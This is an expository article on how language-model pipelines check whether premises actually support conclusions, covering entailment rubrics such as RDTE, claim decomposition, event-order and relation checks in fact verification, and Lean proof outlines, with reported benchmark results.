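Weir and colleagues added a fourth scale, redundancy, which rates whether a premise adds anything to the others. A redundant premise makes the search prove the same thing twice.

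One item is the question of which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The hypothesis is that erosion best explains it, and a language model generated three premises to support this hypothesis.

| Premise | Truth | Relevance | New information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape | 5 | 5 | 5 |
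| The Grand Canyon is a landscape | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The premises and the hypothesis are all true, but the argument scored only 2 for sufficiency because nothing in it connects erosion with the widening of this canyon. Folding, one of the wrong answers to the question, can also change a landscape, so the same argument would lead to the false conclusion that folding made the canyon wide. A builder can test other arguments the same way, by changing the conclusion to a false one, adjusting the premises to match, and checking whether the new premises are true.

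More than 30 written conditions limit the sufficiency score. An argument that leaves out something a ten-year-old would supply can still score 4, but one with a larger gap or a false premise can score at most 3. An argument that assumes an effect without linking it directly to the cause can score at most 2. This limit would apply to an argument that the fare cut caused the rise in ridership merely because the city cut fares and ridership rose.

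Weir and colleagues counted a score of 4 or 5 as a pass. Of the about 1,000 arguments that GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote, only 27% passed, 49% had at least one irrelevant premise, and 36% had a redundant one. Of the arguments rated for truth, 28% had a false premise.

In some of the other 73%, the premises may still entail the conclusion, because RDTE fails any argument that has a false premise or a premise that merely restates the conclusion. It also passes some arguments with small gaps that strict entailment would reject. A pipeline that already checks whether premises are true should record false premises separately to avoid counting the same fault twice.

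### How well models apply the test

A search can call its filter hundreds of times for one question, which made GPT-4 too slow and expensive to use as the filter. Weir and colleagues had GPT-4 rate about 24,000 arguments in each of two subject areas and trained smaller models on its ratings. They compared the smaller models' decisions with the human labels.

Precision is the share of the arguments a model accepts that people also passed, and recall is the share of the arguments people passed that the model accepts. The main measure combines them but gives precision more weight:

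F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

Precision matters more here because a wrongly accepted step can invalidate a tree, whereas the search can often replace a step that was wrongly rejected. The table gives scores out of 100 for school science questions and for HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Precision, science | Recall, science | F0.5, science | F0.5, HotpotQA |
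|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the rubric and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 53 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier dataset's prompt | 40 | 72 | 44 | 48 |
| ChatGPT with the rubric and examples | 31 | 97 | 36 | 35 |
| Entailer | 45 | 68 | 48 | 38 |
| RoBERTa filter from an earlier search program | 33 | 76 | 37 | 36 |
| ChatGPT trained on GPT-4's ratings | 46 | 58 | 48 | 51 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's ratings | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 |

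If 27% of arguments are good, a program that accepts every argument has an F0.5 of about 32, so ChatGPT with the full rubric did little better than no filter. RoBERTa, a far smaller model, did best after training. It outperformed its teacher model by being more selective.

GPT-4 also gave higher ratings than the annotators did. Its scores in the table count only a rating of 5 as a pass. When Weir and colleagues gave it the rubric without examples and also counted a 4 as a pass, its precision on science questions fell from 59 to 39, even though they had written in the prompt that it rarely gives a 5. A pass mark that suits human raters may be too low for a model, so builders should use labelled examples to set it.

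Suppose the search proposes 40 sets of premises for a science hypothesis and 27% of them are good. At the rates in the table, the old RoBERTa filter would keep about 8 good sets and 17 bad ones, and the trained version would keep 6 good and 3 bad. The trained version is much better, but about a third of the steps it accepts are still bad. If each step in a three-step tree independently had a 68% chance of being good, the whole tree would be sound only 31% of the time.

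TreeWise answers a multiple-choice question by looking for a tree for each option. Weir and colleagues ran it with untrained filters and then with the two trained ones. They also had GPT-4 rate every step of the resulting trees and gave each tree the score of its weakest step.

| Questions and evidence | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained | Tree score, untrained | Tree score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
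| Science, from a curated list of facts | 72.8 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| Science, from Wikipedia | 69.0 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, from Wikipedia | 46.1 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 66.6 |

The accuracy gains amount to 14 to 22 questions per test. They are better evidence than the tree scores because GPT-4 both trained the filters and judged the trees, so a filter that had learned GPT-4's mistakes would get higher tree scores for repeating them. Accuracy is still imperfect evidence, since a program can pick the right answer with a bad argument. The trained filter also helped more consistently inside the search than when it only chose among finished trees from two simpler generators, where accuracy changed by between −1.9 and +5.5 points.

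These models date from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a repetition of RDTE with newer ones. Current models probably score higher, but it is unknown by how much. Gupta tested newer models, including o4-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, on a related task in which they received all the facts needed for a tree and had to assemble it. The best result from prompting matched the human tree completely in 30% of cases, and a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model reached 38%. The scoring marks a valid tree as wrong if it combines the facts in a different order, so these figures don't show how many steps were faulty.

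### How strict the standard should be

Few ordinary arguments meet the standard of strict entailment. Premises such as "the city added no new routes" and "ridership stayed flat in similar cities" would persuade many readers that a fare cut caused a rise in ridership. But a new university campus could have caused the rise, so the argument fails a strict test.

A loose standard lets fallacies through. Another RDTE item is the argument that the Chinese city of Ordos lies in the west of the country because it is predominantly rural and such areas are often in the west. The premises may make the conclusion more likely, but they don't establish where the city is, and the annotators gave the argument a 2. Someone told only to reject reasoning that "goes wrong" might have accepted it.

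Two earlier collections, including the one behind Entailer, used general instructions of that kind. Their annotators agreed 70% and 61% of the time, compared with 79% for RDTE. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34 and 0.31 for those collections and 0.53 for RDTE. Most of the earlier arguments were labeled "valid", but Weir and colleagues found many fallacious, irrelevant and redundant ones.

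The detailed rubric may not fully explain the better agreement. RDTE's annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had worked through examples together before annotating. Even they didn't always apply the scales consistently. In the Grand Canyon example, the third premise has the top score for new information but is called redundant in the written explanation.

Blair responds to the dispute by treating sufficiency as a placeholder for whatever standard suits the situation. Weir and colleagues agree and warn that each new subject needs its own rubric. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) use TreeWise with its trained ChatGPT filter on medical exam questions as well as science. They acknowledge that this kind of entailment has no fully formal definition.

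In one of their medical examples, a language model argues that a patient's tests will probably show calcium deposits in the pancreas because her symptoms suggest pancreatitis and such deposits can be a sign of it. But even if most people with the deposits have pancreatitis, it doesn't follow that most people with pancreatitis have the deposits. The system keeps only the general facts from such outputs and discards the arguments. A filter for medical arguments would have to detect this kind of reversal, which a rubric for school science is unlikely to cover.

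Other systems keep the strict standard but handle failures differently. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) describes a program that translates each step of an argument into formal logic and uses a solver to test whether the step follows from the statements it cites. If it doesn't, the program repeats the test with all the original premises. A step that passes only the second time may be correct but cite the wrong support. The program treats a failed check as a failure to verify the step, not as proof that the step is wrong. The solver also checks only the translation, which a language model wrote and which may not preserve the step's meaning.

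*VeriCoT* (2025) presents a method for listing the premises a step would need. A language model then judges whether each premise is acceptable, either because the source document supports it or because it is common sense. This makes hidden assumptions visible, but the hard part becomes deciding whether to accept the added premises, since any argument becomes strictly valid if one adds the premise "if all this is true, then so is the conclusion". In the Grand Canyon example, the language model would have to reject the premise that whatever can change a landscape best explains why this canyon is wide.

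For someone building a pipeline, writing down the missing premise is often more useful than debating whether an argument deserves a 3 or a 4. If the missing premise is that no new campus opened, a reader can decide whether to accept it, and a search engine can look for evidence that one did.

### Separating quotation from inference

Some later tree systems don't test whether the premises are enough to establish the conclusion. *Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) splits a hypothesis by its grammar and assumes that the hypothesis is exactly as probable as all its parts being true together. In one of the paper's examples, the claim that a hurricane affected Barbuda, Cuba and Haiti becomes one claim about Barbuda and one about Haiti. Cuba may have been left out only to shorten the example for print, but a program that made this split would never check Cuba, and because it assumes the probabilities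 are equal, it wouldn't detect the omission.

*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a summary agrees with its source document, and tests inferences separately from statements found directly in the source. GPT-4o splits the summary into sub-claims that stay close to its original sentences, then sorts them into three groups.

- Extractive sub-claims are those that a passage in the source directly supports or refutes. Two small verifiers check each one, and the system rejects it only if both do.
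- Inferential sub-claims require reasoning from the source. The language model lists supporting facts, judges whether they support the sub-claim, and writes out the argument in numbered steps that cite earlier ones. It then checks the argument step by step and can reverse its first judgement.
- Unverifiable sub-claims include opinions and general knowledge unrelated to the subject of the source. The system ignores them.

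The summary passes only if every extractive and inferential sub-claim passes. In one example, the claim is that SriLankan Airlines flies only Airbus aircraft, apart from a discontinued air-taxi service. According to the numbered argument, this claim is unsupported because the source confirms that the air taxis ended but doesn't describe the current fleet. A reader who disagrees can see which statement to challenge.

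Oomen and colleagues tested the system on five datasets. Its average balanced accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for GPT-4o on whole summaries and 76.1% for Bespoke-MiniCheck, a trained 7-billion-parameter verifier. On the Wikipedia sentences of WiCE, where 58% of the sub-claims are inferential, the system had the highest score, 83.7% compared with 83.0% for Bespoke-MiniCheck, but with 358 examples that difference could easily be due to chance.

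They also tested the method without sorting the sub-claims. Treating every sub-claim as extractive lowered the average to 67.2%, and treating every one as inferential lowered it to 72.6%. This suggests that the inferential path helps. However, on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, treating every sub-claim as extractive lowered the score by ten points, which is odd because only 2.1% of the sub-claims there are inferential. A handful of summaries may account for much of that drop.

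The inferential check uses a loose standard: the model is instructed not to be pedantic and to reject only claims that are clearly and strongly refutable. In the bus fare example, the supporting facts might be that the city cut fares and that ridership then rose. The model could easily accept that the cut caused the rise, since nothing contradicts it. To catch insufficient premises, a builder could change the prompt so that the model looks for other explanations of the same facts.

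*SAFE* (2026), which is not the 2024 system of the same name, also distinguishes factual steps, which take a fact from a passage, from logical steps, which draw an inference. It first checks whether each step is useful and relevant. A factual step must then have explicit support in the passage, and a logical step must be a valid calculation, comparison or inference.

### Checking reasoning in blocks

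The same problem arises when a language model has written out its reasoning and a verifier must find the faulty step. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) represents the reasoning as a graph. Each statement is a node, and an arrow runs from each premise to the statements that depend on it. The arrows can't form a loop, so no statement can support itself.

The verifier works through the graph in an order that puts premises before conclusions. A statement v passes if

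every premise of v has passed, and v follows from those premises.

A language model judges whether v follows from the premises. The method stops at the first failure, which identifies the faulty step. A user can check single statements or group several into a block, and can show the model only the direct premises or all the statements that have passed so far.

Fang and colleagues used sums to test single statements. They started with a row of up to eight four-digit numbers, added each neighbouring pair to make the next row, and continued until one number remained. With eight numbers, this takes 28 additions. Half the solutions had one wrong digit. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the verifier accepted a correct solution and how often it found the first error in a faulty one.

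For solutions with 28 additions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it read the whole solution and 98.1 when it checked each addition separately. For solutions with a single addition, the two methods scored almost the same. Splitting clearly helps when a long argument has an explicit structure and every step is easy. However, a calculator would check these additions better, and in most prose the dependencies between statements are harder to identify.

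For ordinary mathematical reasoning, the method therefore treats each paragraph as a block and shows the verifier all the earlier paragraphs. Fang and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, a set of language-model solutions in which people have marked the first error. The table gives results, in per cent, for its olympiad-level problems.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted, whole | Correct solutions accepted, blocks | First errors found, whole | First errors found, blocks |
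|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0 | 74.9 | 25.4 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.0 | 79.9 | 22.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.5 | 84.0 | 33.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0 | 64.6 | 30.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.1 | 67.2 | 47.3 | 57.6 |

All five models found more errors when checking in blocks, but four of them also rejected more correct solutions. Llama 3.3 rejected 35% of correct solutions, up from 10%. Even with blocks, the models missed or misplaced the first error in at least 42% of the faulty solutions. These are small or older models, and stronger ones may gain less from blocks.

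Fang and colleagues also compared blocks with PARC, a method that first picks out the few premises each step needs. On a set of easier competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 75.2 with blocks and 66.5 with PARC. The comparison is approximate because they took PARC's figures from its developers instead of running it themselves. They attribute the gap to mistakes in picking premises, since a verifier that isn't given a necessary premise will reject a good step.

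Showing the verifier everything avoids that mistake but makes it harder to test whether the premises are enough. The dependency graph then records only the order of the paragraphs, and a pass no longer shows which premises a step relies on. If someone later withdraws a premise, the builder can't tell which conclusions to check again.

A chain of correct steps can also fail to establish its conclusion. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) adds a check for this. After testing each step against the original premises, its program collects the true steps that add something new and determines whether they contain a complete path to the conclusion. In the Grand Canyon example, each premise would pass as a true statement, and only a check of this kind would show that the premises don't establish erosion as the cause.

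## Checking the relations between the parts

Splitting a text can lose relations other than cause. Even if each fact is true on its own, the text can be wrong about the order of events, a comparison, or whether several facts are about the same person.

### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version contains only events that happened, but it puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

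The benchmark starts from summaries of television episodes and books, each paired with the full transcript or text. GPT-4o-mini lists the events of a summary in chronological order, and a program shuffles the list. The model then writes a new summary one event at a time, with instructions that each new event happens after those already written. When the model received the whole shuffled list at once, it often failed to keep the new order.

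Zheng and colleagues set the difficulty by the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. A list of n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten events make 45 pairs. The easy level reverses 80–90% of the pairs, medium 55–65%, hard 30–40% and extreme 5–15%. With ten events, an extreme item has only three to six reversed pairs.

Each of the 1,303 items has a true summary and a false one at every level. The source texts average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. The table shows each method's AUC, the percentage of the time it scores a true summary above a false one, so guessing would give 50.

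| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than chance. It and the whole-text reading both used GPT-4o-mini, so the 14-point gap between them comes from the method, not the model. AlignScore's small lead over chance probably has little to do with order. The lead is the same at every level of difficulty, and a measure that only counts shared words scored 54, which suggests that the true and false summaries differ slightly in wording.

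DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. Its decomposer separates events from descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", whose truth doesn't depend on order. A verifier checks every sub-claim against the source. A third component, the sorter, then arranges the correct events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the summary gives. The order score is 1 minus the share of pairs that differ between the two lists, and

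DoveScore = w × (share of events that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − w) × (share of descriptions that are correct),

where w is the share of sub-claims that are events.

DoveScore scored over 8 points higher than the best earlier method that splits the text, but only one point higher than the same model reading the whole text. Its main advantage is that the two lists show which events changed places. If two neighbouring events swap places in a summary with ten true events, the order score is still 1 − 1/45, or about 0.98, even if the swap reverses who provoked whom. A builder should therefore look at the reversed pairs as well as the score.

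DoveScore also doesn't check whether one event caused another, so it would accept a story that wrongly says a fare cut in March caused a rise in ridership in June.

Zheng and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small. A current model would probably score above 64 when given the whole text. FActScore would gain much less from a better model, because even a perfect verifier would have only true leaves to check.

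### True facts about different people

Language models also merge people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a generated biography in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure. The biography describes no real person, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

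The sub-claims here leave out a joint condition, that both are about the same person. "Someone called Dick Hanley was born in 1936" and "someone called Dick Hanley died in 1970" can both be true even if they describe different people. Rewriting the sub-claims to stand alone doesn't add this condition, since each already gives the full name.

Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader of the paragraph would take to be about the same person. It then picks the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. In the Hanley biography, all the facts form one group, so either the facts about the swimmer or those about the other man must fail.

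To see how often models make this mistake, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (an average of 4.6). They gave the models retrieved passages about people with the same name and asked for a biography. Human annotators and an automatic version of the method scored the same 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | D-FActScore, automatic |
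|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the measure that ignores whether a biography merges different people, but it loses that lead on the measure that penalizes merging. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tends to copy sentences from the passages, which keeps each fact correct, while Tulu copies less but is better at keeping people apart. The automatic version ranks the models in the same order as the annotators do, but its scores are 4 to 8 points too high. For Llama, the gap between the two measures is 9 points with automatic scoring and 16 with the annotators' scores.

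The method needs evidence that is already sorted by person, as Wikipedia's pages are. On the open web, a pipeline would first have to work out which pages are about the same person. The names were also deliberately ambiguous, so these gaps are weak evidence of how often the error occurs in ordinary use.

Chiang and Lee also mention a kind of error they did not test, a false causal link between true facts. Their example is the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. They knew of no earlier work that evaluated such errors.

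### Claims with a true main point

Many false claims in test sets have an obvious error, such as a changed number or a swapped name. A model can reject these by checking only the most prominent part of the claim. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, wrote false claims that defeat this shortcut, which they call compositionally infeasible claims. Such a claim meets two conditions:

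- a single piece of the evidence supports its most prominent part
- one or more pieces of the evidence, taken together, contradict some other part.

To make one, GPT-5 mini starts from a true claim and builds a graph with three layers. The bottom layer has five observations taken directly from the evidence. The middle layer has three statements, each relating at least two observations, and the top layer has three interpretations, each drawing on at least two middle statements. The model then alters one statement in the middle or top layer and rewrites the claim to match, leaving all the observations unchanged.

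One original claim, about a chart, says that an image-recognition model outperforms a baseline by about 0.15 at one noise level. The altered claim says that the model keeps a similar lead across most of the noise levels shown. In another example, a table shows that one version of a method has the highest accuracy, and the altered claim says that the method has the highest accuracy in every setting. A third claim says that women of any ethnic background can join a clinical trial that in fact admits only Japanese women. A single line of the eligibility criteria refutes this third claim, so not every item requires the verifier to combine evidence.

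The final set has 203 claims about clinical trials (from the NLI4CT dataset), 200 about scientific tables (SciTab) and 180 about charts (SciVer). One of the researchers checked every item and could see which statement the program had altered. This made the intended error easy to confirm, but a reader without that information might have found more of the claims ambiguous.

In all three domains, all eight commercial models rejected a smaller share of these claims than of ordinary false ones. According to the paper's results table, the drop was 5.4 to 14.2 percentage points on clinical trials (the text gives a different range, which the table doesn't support), 2.0 to 15.0 on tables and 4.8 to 26.7 on charts. With about 200 claims per domain, chance could explain a drop of a few points for one model, but not a drop in all 24 combinations of model and domain. The table shows results for five of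 the models on charts, in per cent.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Infeasible claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6 | 87.3 | 60.6 |
| o4-mini | 78.9 | 87.8 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.4 | 84.5 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9 | 92.5 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6 | 94.8 | 83.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score far better than Gemini in the last column, but they also reject almost half of the true claims. Gemini and Claude both average 68 across the first and last columns, while GPT-5 mini has the best average, 76. GPT-5 mini also wrote the false claims, which may have helped it, but having Gemini reword a sample of them made no consistent difference to GPT-5 mini's results.

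### Why listing the sub-claims did not help

Liu and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3.0 Flash checks a claim better if it first lists everything the claim asserts. In two prompts, they told the model either to reject a claim only if the evidence contradicted it (the lenient rule) or to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part (the strict rule). In two more versions, the model listed the sub-claims first and then applied the lenient or the strict rule to each.

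Listing the sub-claims amplified the effect of whichever rule the model was following. The model accepted the most claims when it listed the sub-claims under the lenient rule and the fewest when it listed them under the strict one. When it listed them under the strict rule, it rejected more infeasible claims but also more true ones.

Liu and colleagues plotted the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted for each prompt. The points lie along one smooth curve, as expected if the prompts change only how strict the judge is. Getting better at telling true claims from false ones would move a judge off the curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its ordinary prompt falls on the same curve, so its resistance to these false claims seems to come from strictness.

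This is probably because listing what to check doesn't make any item easier to check. For the chart, a good list includes "the lead holds across most noise levels", but the model still has to compare two lines at nine points to judge this. If it can't do this reliably, it must reject the claim under the strict rule, so it will reject true claims of this form as well as false ones.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues looked for the step at which the models fail. They gave all eight models the evidence together with parts of the original, unaltered graph. Adding the observations alone did not consistently improve the results, so finding the relevant facts was not the main difficulty. Adding the middle layer, which states how the observations relate, helped the models reject more of the infeasible claims. With the full graph, they rejected nearly all of these claims for trials and tables,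 but for charts they only returned to the rejection rate they had without a graph.

The full-graph result is less impressive than it looks, because the graph contains the correct version of whatever statement the false claim altered. The model only has to detect a contradiction between two sentences. The comparison also covers only false claims, so a model that rejected more claims, whether true or false, would improve on it too. A real pipeline would have to write the relations itself and could get them wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that builders should put more effort into stating and checking the intermediate relations, and less into retrieving more isolated facts.

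Training did not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on claims of this kind, but it learned to reject more claims in general without reasoning better about them.

### Scoring the link separately

Several systems check the relation itself. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LOREFACT*, use the example "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth". Both parts are true, but a planet's mass does not directly determine how fast it rotates. They ran three existing pipelines on 50 PolitiFact statements that depended on such relations. The pipelines omitted the relation in 48%, 60% and 78% of cases.

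Their own pipeline, LoRe-Factcheck, evaluates each sentence twice. One branch splits the sentence into facts and calculates the share that are true. In the other, GPT-4o decides whether the sentence contains a causal, conditional, temporal or concessive relation (one expressed by a word like "although"). If it does, the program searches for evidence about the relation, and five language models vote on whether it holds. The sentence's score is

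α × (share of facts that are true) + β × (1 if the relation holds, 0 if not),

where α and β are weights that add up to 1. The sentence about Mars gets 1 for its facts, 0 for its link and 0.5 overall.

Keeping the two results separate shows an editor whether to correct a fact or an inference. Adding them together brings back the problem with averages, because the sentence about Mars lowers the overall score of a ten-sentence text only to 0.95 if the other nine sentences are perfect. A builder could instead keep the two branches and reject any sentence that fails either one.

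The method also looks only within individual sentences and assigns each one a single main relation. If "ridership rose" and "the city had cut fares" are in separate sentences, neither sentence contains a link to check. A story with its events reordered across sentences could pass for the same reason. The four relations do not include comparisons.

The LoReFact dataset has 1,080 long answers containing 5,706 statements of relations, of which 3,358 are causal. GPT-4o wrote the answers and was instructed to include errors, so 78% of the statements are false. Studies that use the dataset should therefore report results for true and false relations separately. Two annotators agreed on 92% of cases, which suggests that people can judge relations fairly consistently when the text states them explicitly.

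*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) uses fixed rules instead of a vote. The program extracts events from the claim and the evidence and labels the relations between them as "cause", "prevent", "intend" or "enable". If the claim is that daily exercise causes muscle fatigue and the evidence is that daily exercise triggers recovery, which prevents fatigue, the program uses the rules to find a contradiction.

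The rules also let causes form chains, so if A causes C and C causes B, then A causes B. This is risky when some of the links come from general knowledge, because the chain may then show only that A could have caused B, when the claim is that it did. For example, evidence that cheaper tickets attract passengers could complete a chain from the fare cut to the rise in ridership, even if petrol prices caused the rise in this city.

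The program reached an F1 of 0.50 on 86 pairs of claims and evidence chosen to suit the rules, while GPT-4o mini reached 0.67 without any rules. Many failures came from event extraction. In one case, the program couldn't connect a claim about 5G with evidence about non-ionizing radiation because it lacked the information that 5G is an example of it. Rebboud and colleagues present the program mainly as a source of explanations. It is better suited to showing an editor why a verdict might be wrong than to giving the verdict.

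### Sound claims that mislead

A pipeline can correctly check every relation a claim states and still miss the relations that readers infer. Most readers of "the city cut fares and ridership rose" will conclude that the fare cut led to the rise in ridership, although the sentence doesn't state a cause.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that pipelines that use formal logic are systematically prone to accepting misleading claims. These pipelines translate a claim into a formula and accept it if it follows from premises known to be true. But people draw conclusions from a claim that don't logically follow from it, so a claim can pass the test and still leave readers with a false belief.

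Suppose the only known fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. The following claims can all be derived from it.

| Claim that follows | What readers tend to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10% | Other countries may face the increase |
| If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10% | If interest rates do decrease, the tariffs will not go up |
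| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10% | It is possible that they will not |

The first claim follows because "A or B" is true whenever A is. The second follows because formal logic treats "if B then A" as true whenever A is true. The known fact supports none of the inferences in the right-hand column, and the last one contradicts it.

Chan and colleagues propose a step called claim expansion, in which a language model lists what people would probably infer from a claim. The pipeline checks each inference and scores the claim by the share of inferences that the evidence supports. They treat the model's human-like habits of reasoning as an advantage for this step, and they warn that training models to follow formal logic strictly could remove that advantage.

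The best reply is that a soundness test isn't meant to detect misleading claims, so a builder can keep it and add a second test for implications. Chan and colleagues answer that neither way of combining the tests works. If a claim has to pass both, the pipeline will reject reasonable statements that aren't strictly provable. For instance, "the Fed may not raise rates" doesn't logically follow from "the Fed may raise rates", but nobody would object to the inference. If a claim only has to pass one, misleading claims will get through by passing the soundness test.

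The dilemma only arises if the pipeline has to combine both results into one verdict. The pipeline could instead report that the evidence supports the claim as worded but not what readers are likely to infer from it. It should also score implications separately from sub-claims, because a false implication, unlike a false sub-claim from a faithful split, doesn't refute the original claim.

Chan and colleagues support their argument with constructed examples rather than an experiment, so nobody yet knows how often claim expansion would catch a misleading claim or add an inference that no reader draws. The argument matters most for political claims and advertising, where writers choose their words carefully.

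### Adding the relations and reading the whole

Adding a sub-claim repairs a missing causal relation, and it also works for the other relations. The table shows which sub-claims to add to a split that keeps only the separate facts.

| Relation | Separate facts | Sub-claim to add |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The city cut fares; ridership rose | The rise came after the cut |
| Cause | The city cut fares; ridership rose | The cut caused the rise |
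| Comparison | Bus ridership rose 20 per cent; tram ridership rose 5 per cent | Both figures cover the same period and count passengers the same way |
| Joint condition | A city cut fares; a city gained riders | The same city did both |
| Scope | Ridership rose on one route | It rose on most routes |

Decomposers won't reliably add sub-claims that state relations unless a builder asks for them. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a step after the first split that looks for incomplete and missing facts, and reports that this preserves more of the relations. *FactReasoner* (2025) uses relations for another purpose. It describes a graph of how the sub-claims and the retrieved passages bear on each other, which the program uses to work out whether each sub-claim is true. This may improve the verdicts on individual sub-claims, but a claimed cause still needs a sub-claim of its own.

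Each added relation requires a search and a call to the verifier. Checking the order of events takes few of these. If a story has twelve events, 11 checks that each one came before the next settle the order of all 66 pairs. Checking some causal relations doesn't settle the rest in this way, so the pipeline should check only those that the text states or that readers would clearly infer. Comparisons between quantities often take the least work, since a program can compare the two numbers once the pipeline has confirmed that they measure the same thing.

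The larger drawback of adding causal leaves is that the pipeline will mark more claims as unsupported, including some true ones. Many pages will report that a city cut fares or that ridership rose, but few will explain why. Somebody then has to decide what to do with the unsupported claims.

The second remedy is to check the whole text against all the evidence at once, which can also catch relations that run across sentences. This takes only one more model call, but the prompt has to hold all the evidence, which for MontageLie means thousands of words per summary.

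A model that reads the whole text is also easy to mislead. *ReportLogic* (2026), a study of the logic of long research reports, found that superficial features such as wordiness often influenced language models acting as judges. It also found that letting the judges reason at length could hide broken links between claims and their support. A builder can reduce this risk by asking the model to list each relation that the evidence doesn't support, along with the two facts it connects, instead of giving a score. The pipeline can then check each listed relation as a new leaf. This requires a second round of searches, but only for texts in which the model finds an unsupported relation.

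The extra leaf is usually enough for a single sentence with one "because". In a long narrative, most of the relations are implicit, so the whole-text reading should come first.

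## Checking a proof outline before proving its lemmas

A formal proof states every relation explicitly, so a proof assistant can check exactly whether a set of lemmas is enough to prove a theorem, even before anyone has proved the lemmas. By contrast, even the best filter that Weir and colleagues tested on ordinary arguments accepted many bad steps.

### How the placeholder works

In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean treats the statement as proved but prints a warning. A writer can therefore outline a proof by stating each lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof, then deriving the theorem from the lemmas without using `sorry`. If the outline compiles, the derivation is valid and only the lemmas still need proofs.

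Suppose a language model claims that 12 divides N = n(n + 1)(n + 2) for every whole number n. The claim is false, because n = 1 gives N = 6. The model might write this outline:

```lean
theorem twelve_a (n : ℕ) : 12 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  have h6 : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  omega
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides", and each `have` line states a lemma. The last line calls `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, to derive the theorem from the two lemmas.

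Both lemmas are true, since any three consecutive numbers include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number. The step from the lemmas to the theorem is invalid, though, because 6 is divisible by 2 and 6 but not by 12. So `omega` fails and Lean rejects the outline. No other procedure could prove the step either, because combining it with the proofs of the lemmas would prove a false theorem.

A second outline uses different lemmas:

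```lean
theorem twelve_b (n : ℕ) : 12 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  have h4 : 4 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  omega
```

Lean accepts this outline, because 12 divides every number that both 3 and 4 divide. But the second lemma, `h4`, is false, and n = 1 is again a counterexample. The outline check doesn't examine the lemmas, so the fault appears only when someone tests `h4` or tries to prove it.

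| Lemmas | Are they true? | Does the theorem follow? | Where the fault appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 divide N | Both are | No | In the outline check |
| 3 and 4 divide N | Only the first is | Yes | In work on the lemma |

Every outline of a false theorem has at least one of these faults.

Builders learn more when Lean accepts an outline than when it rejects one. Lean rejects outlines with invalid steps, but it also rejects an outline that misspells a library theorem's name, or whose last line calls a procedure too weak to prove a valid step. A rejected outline is therefore unproven, and it may need only a small correction.

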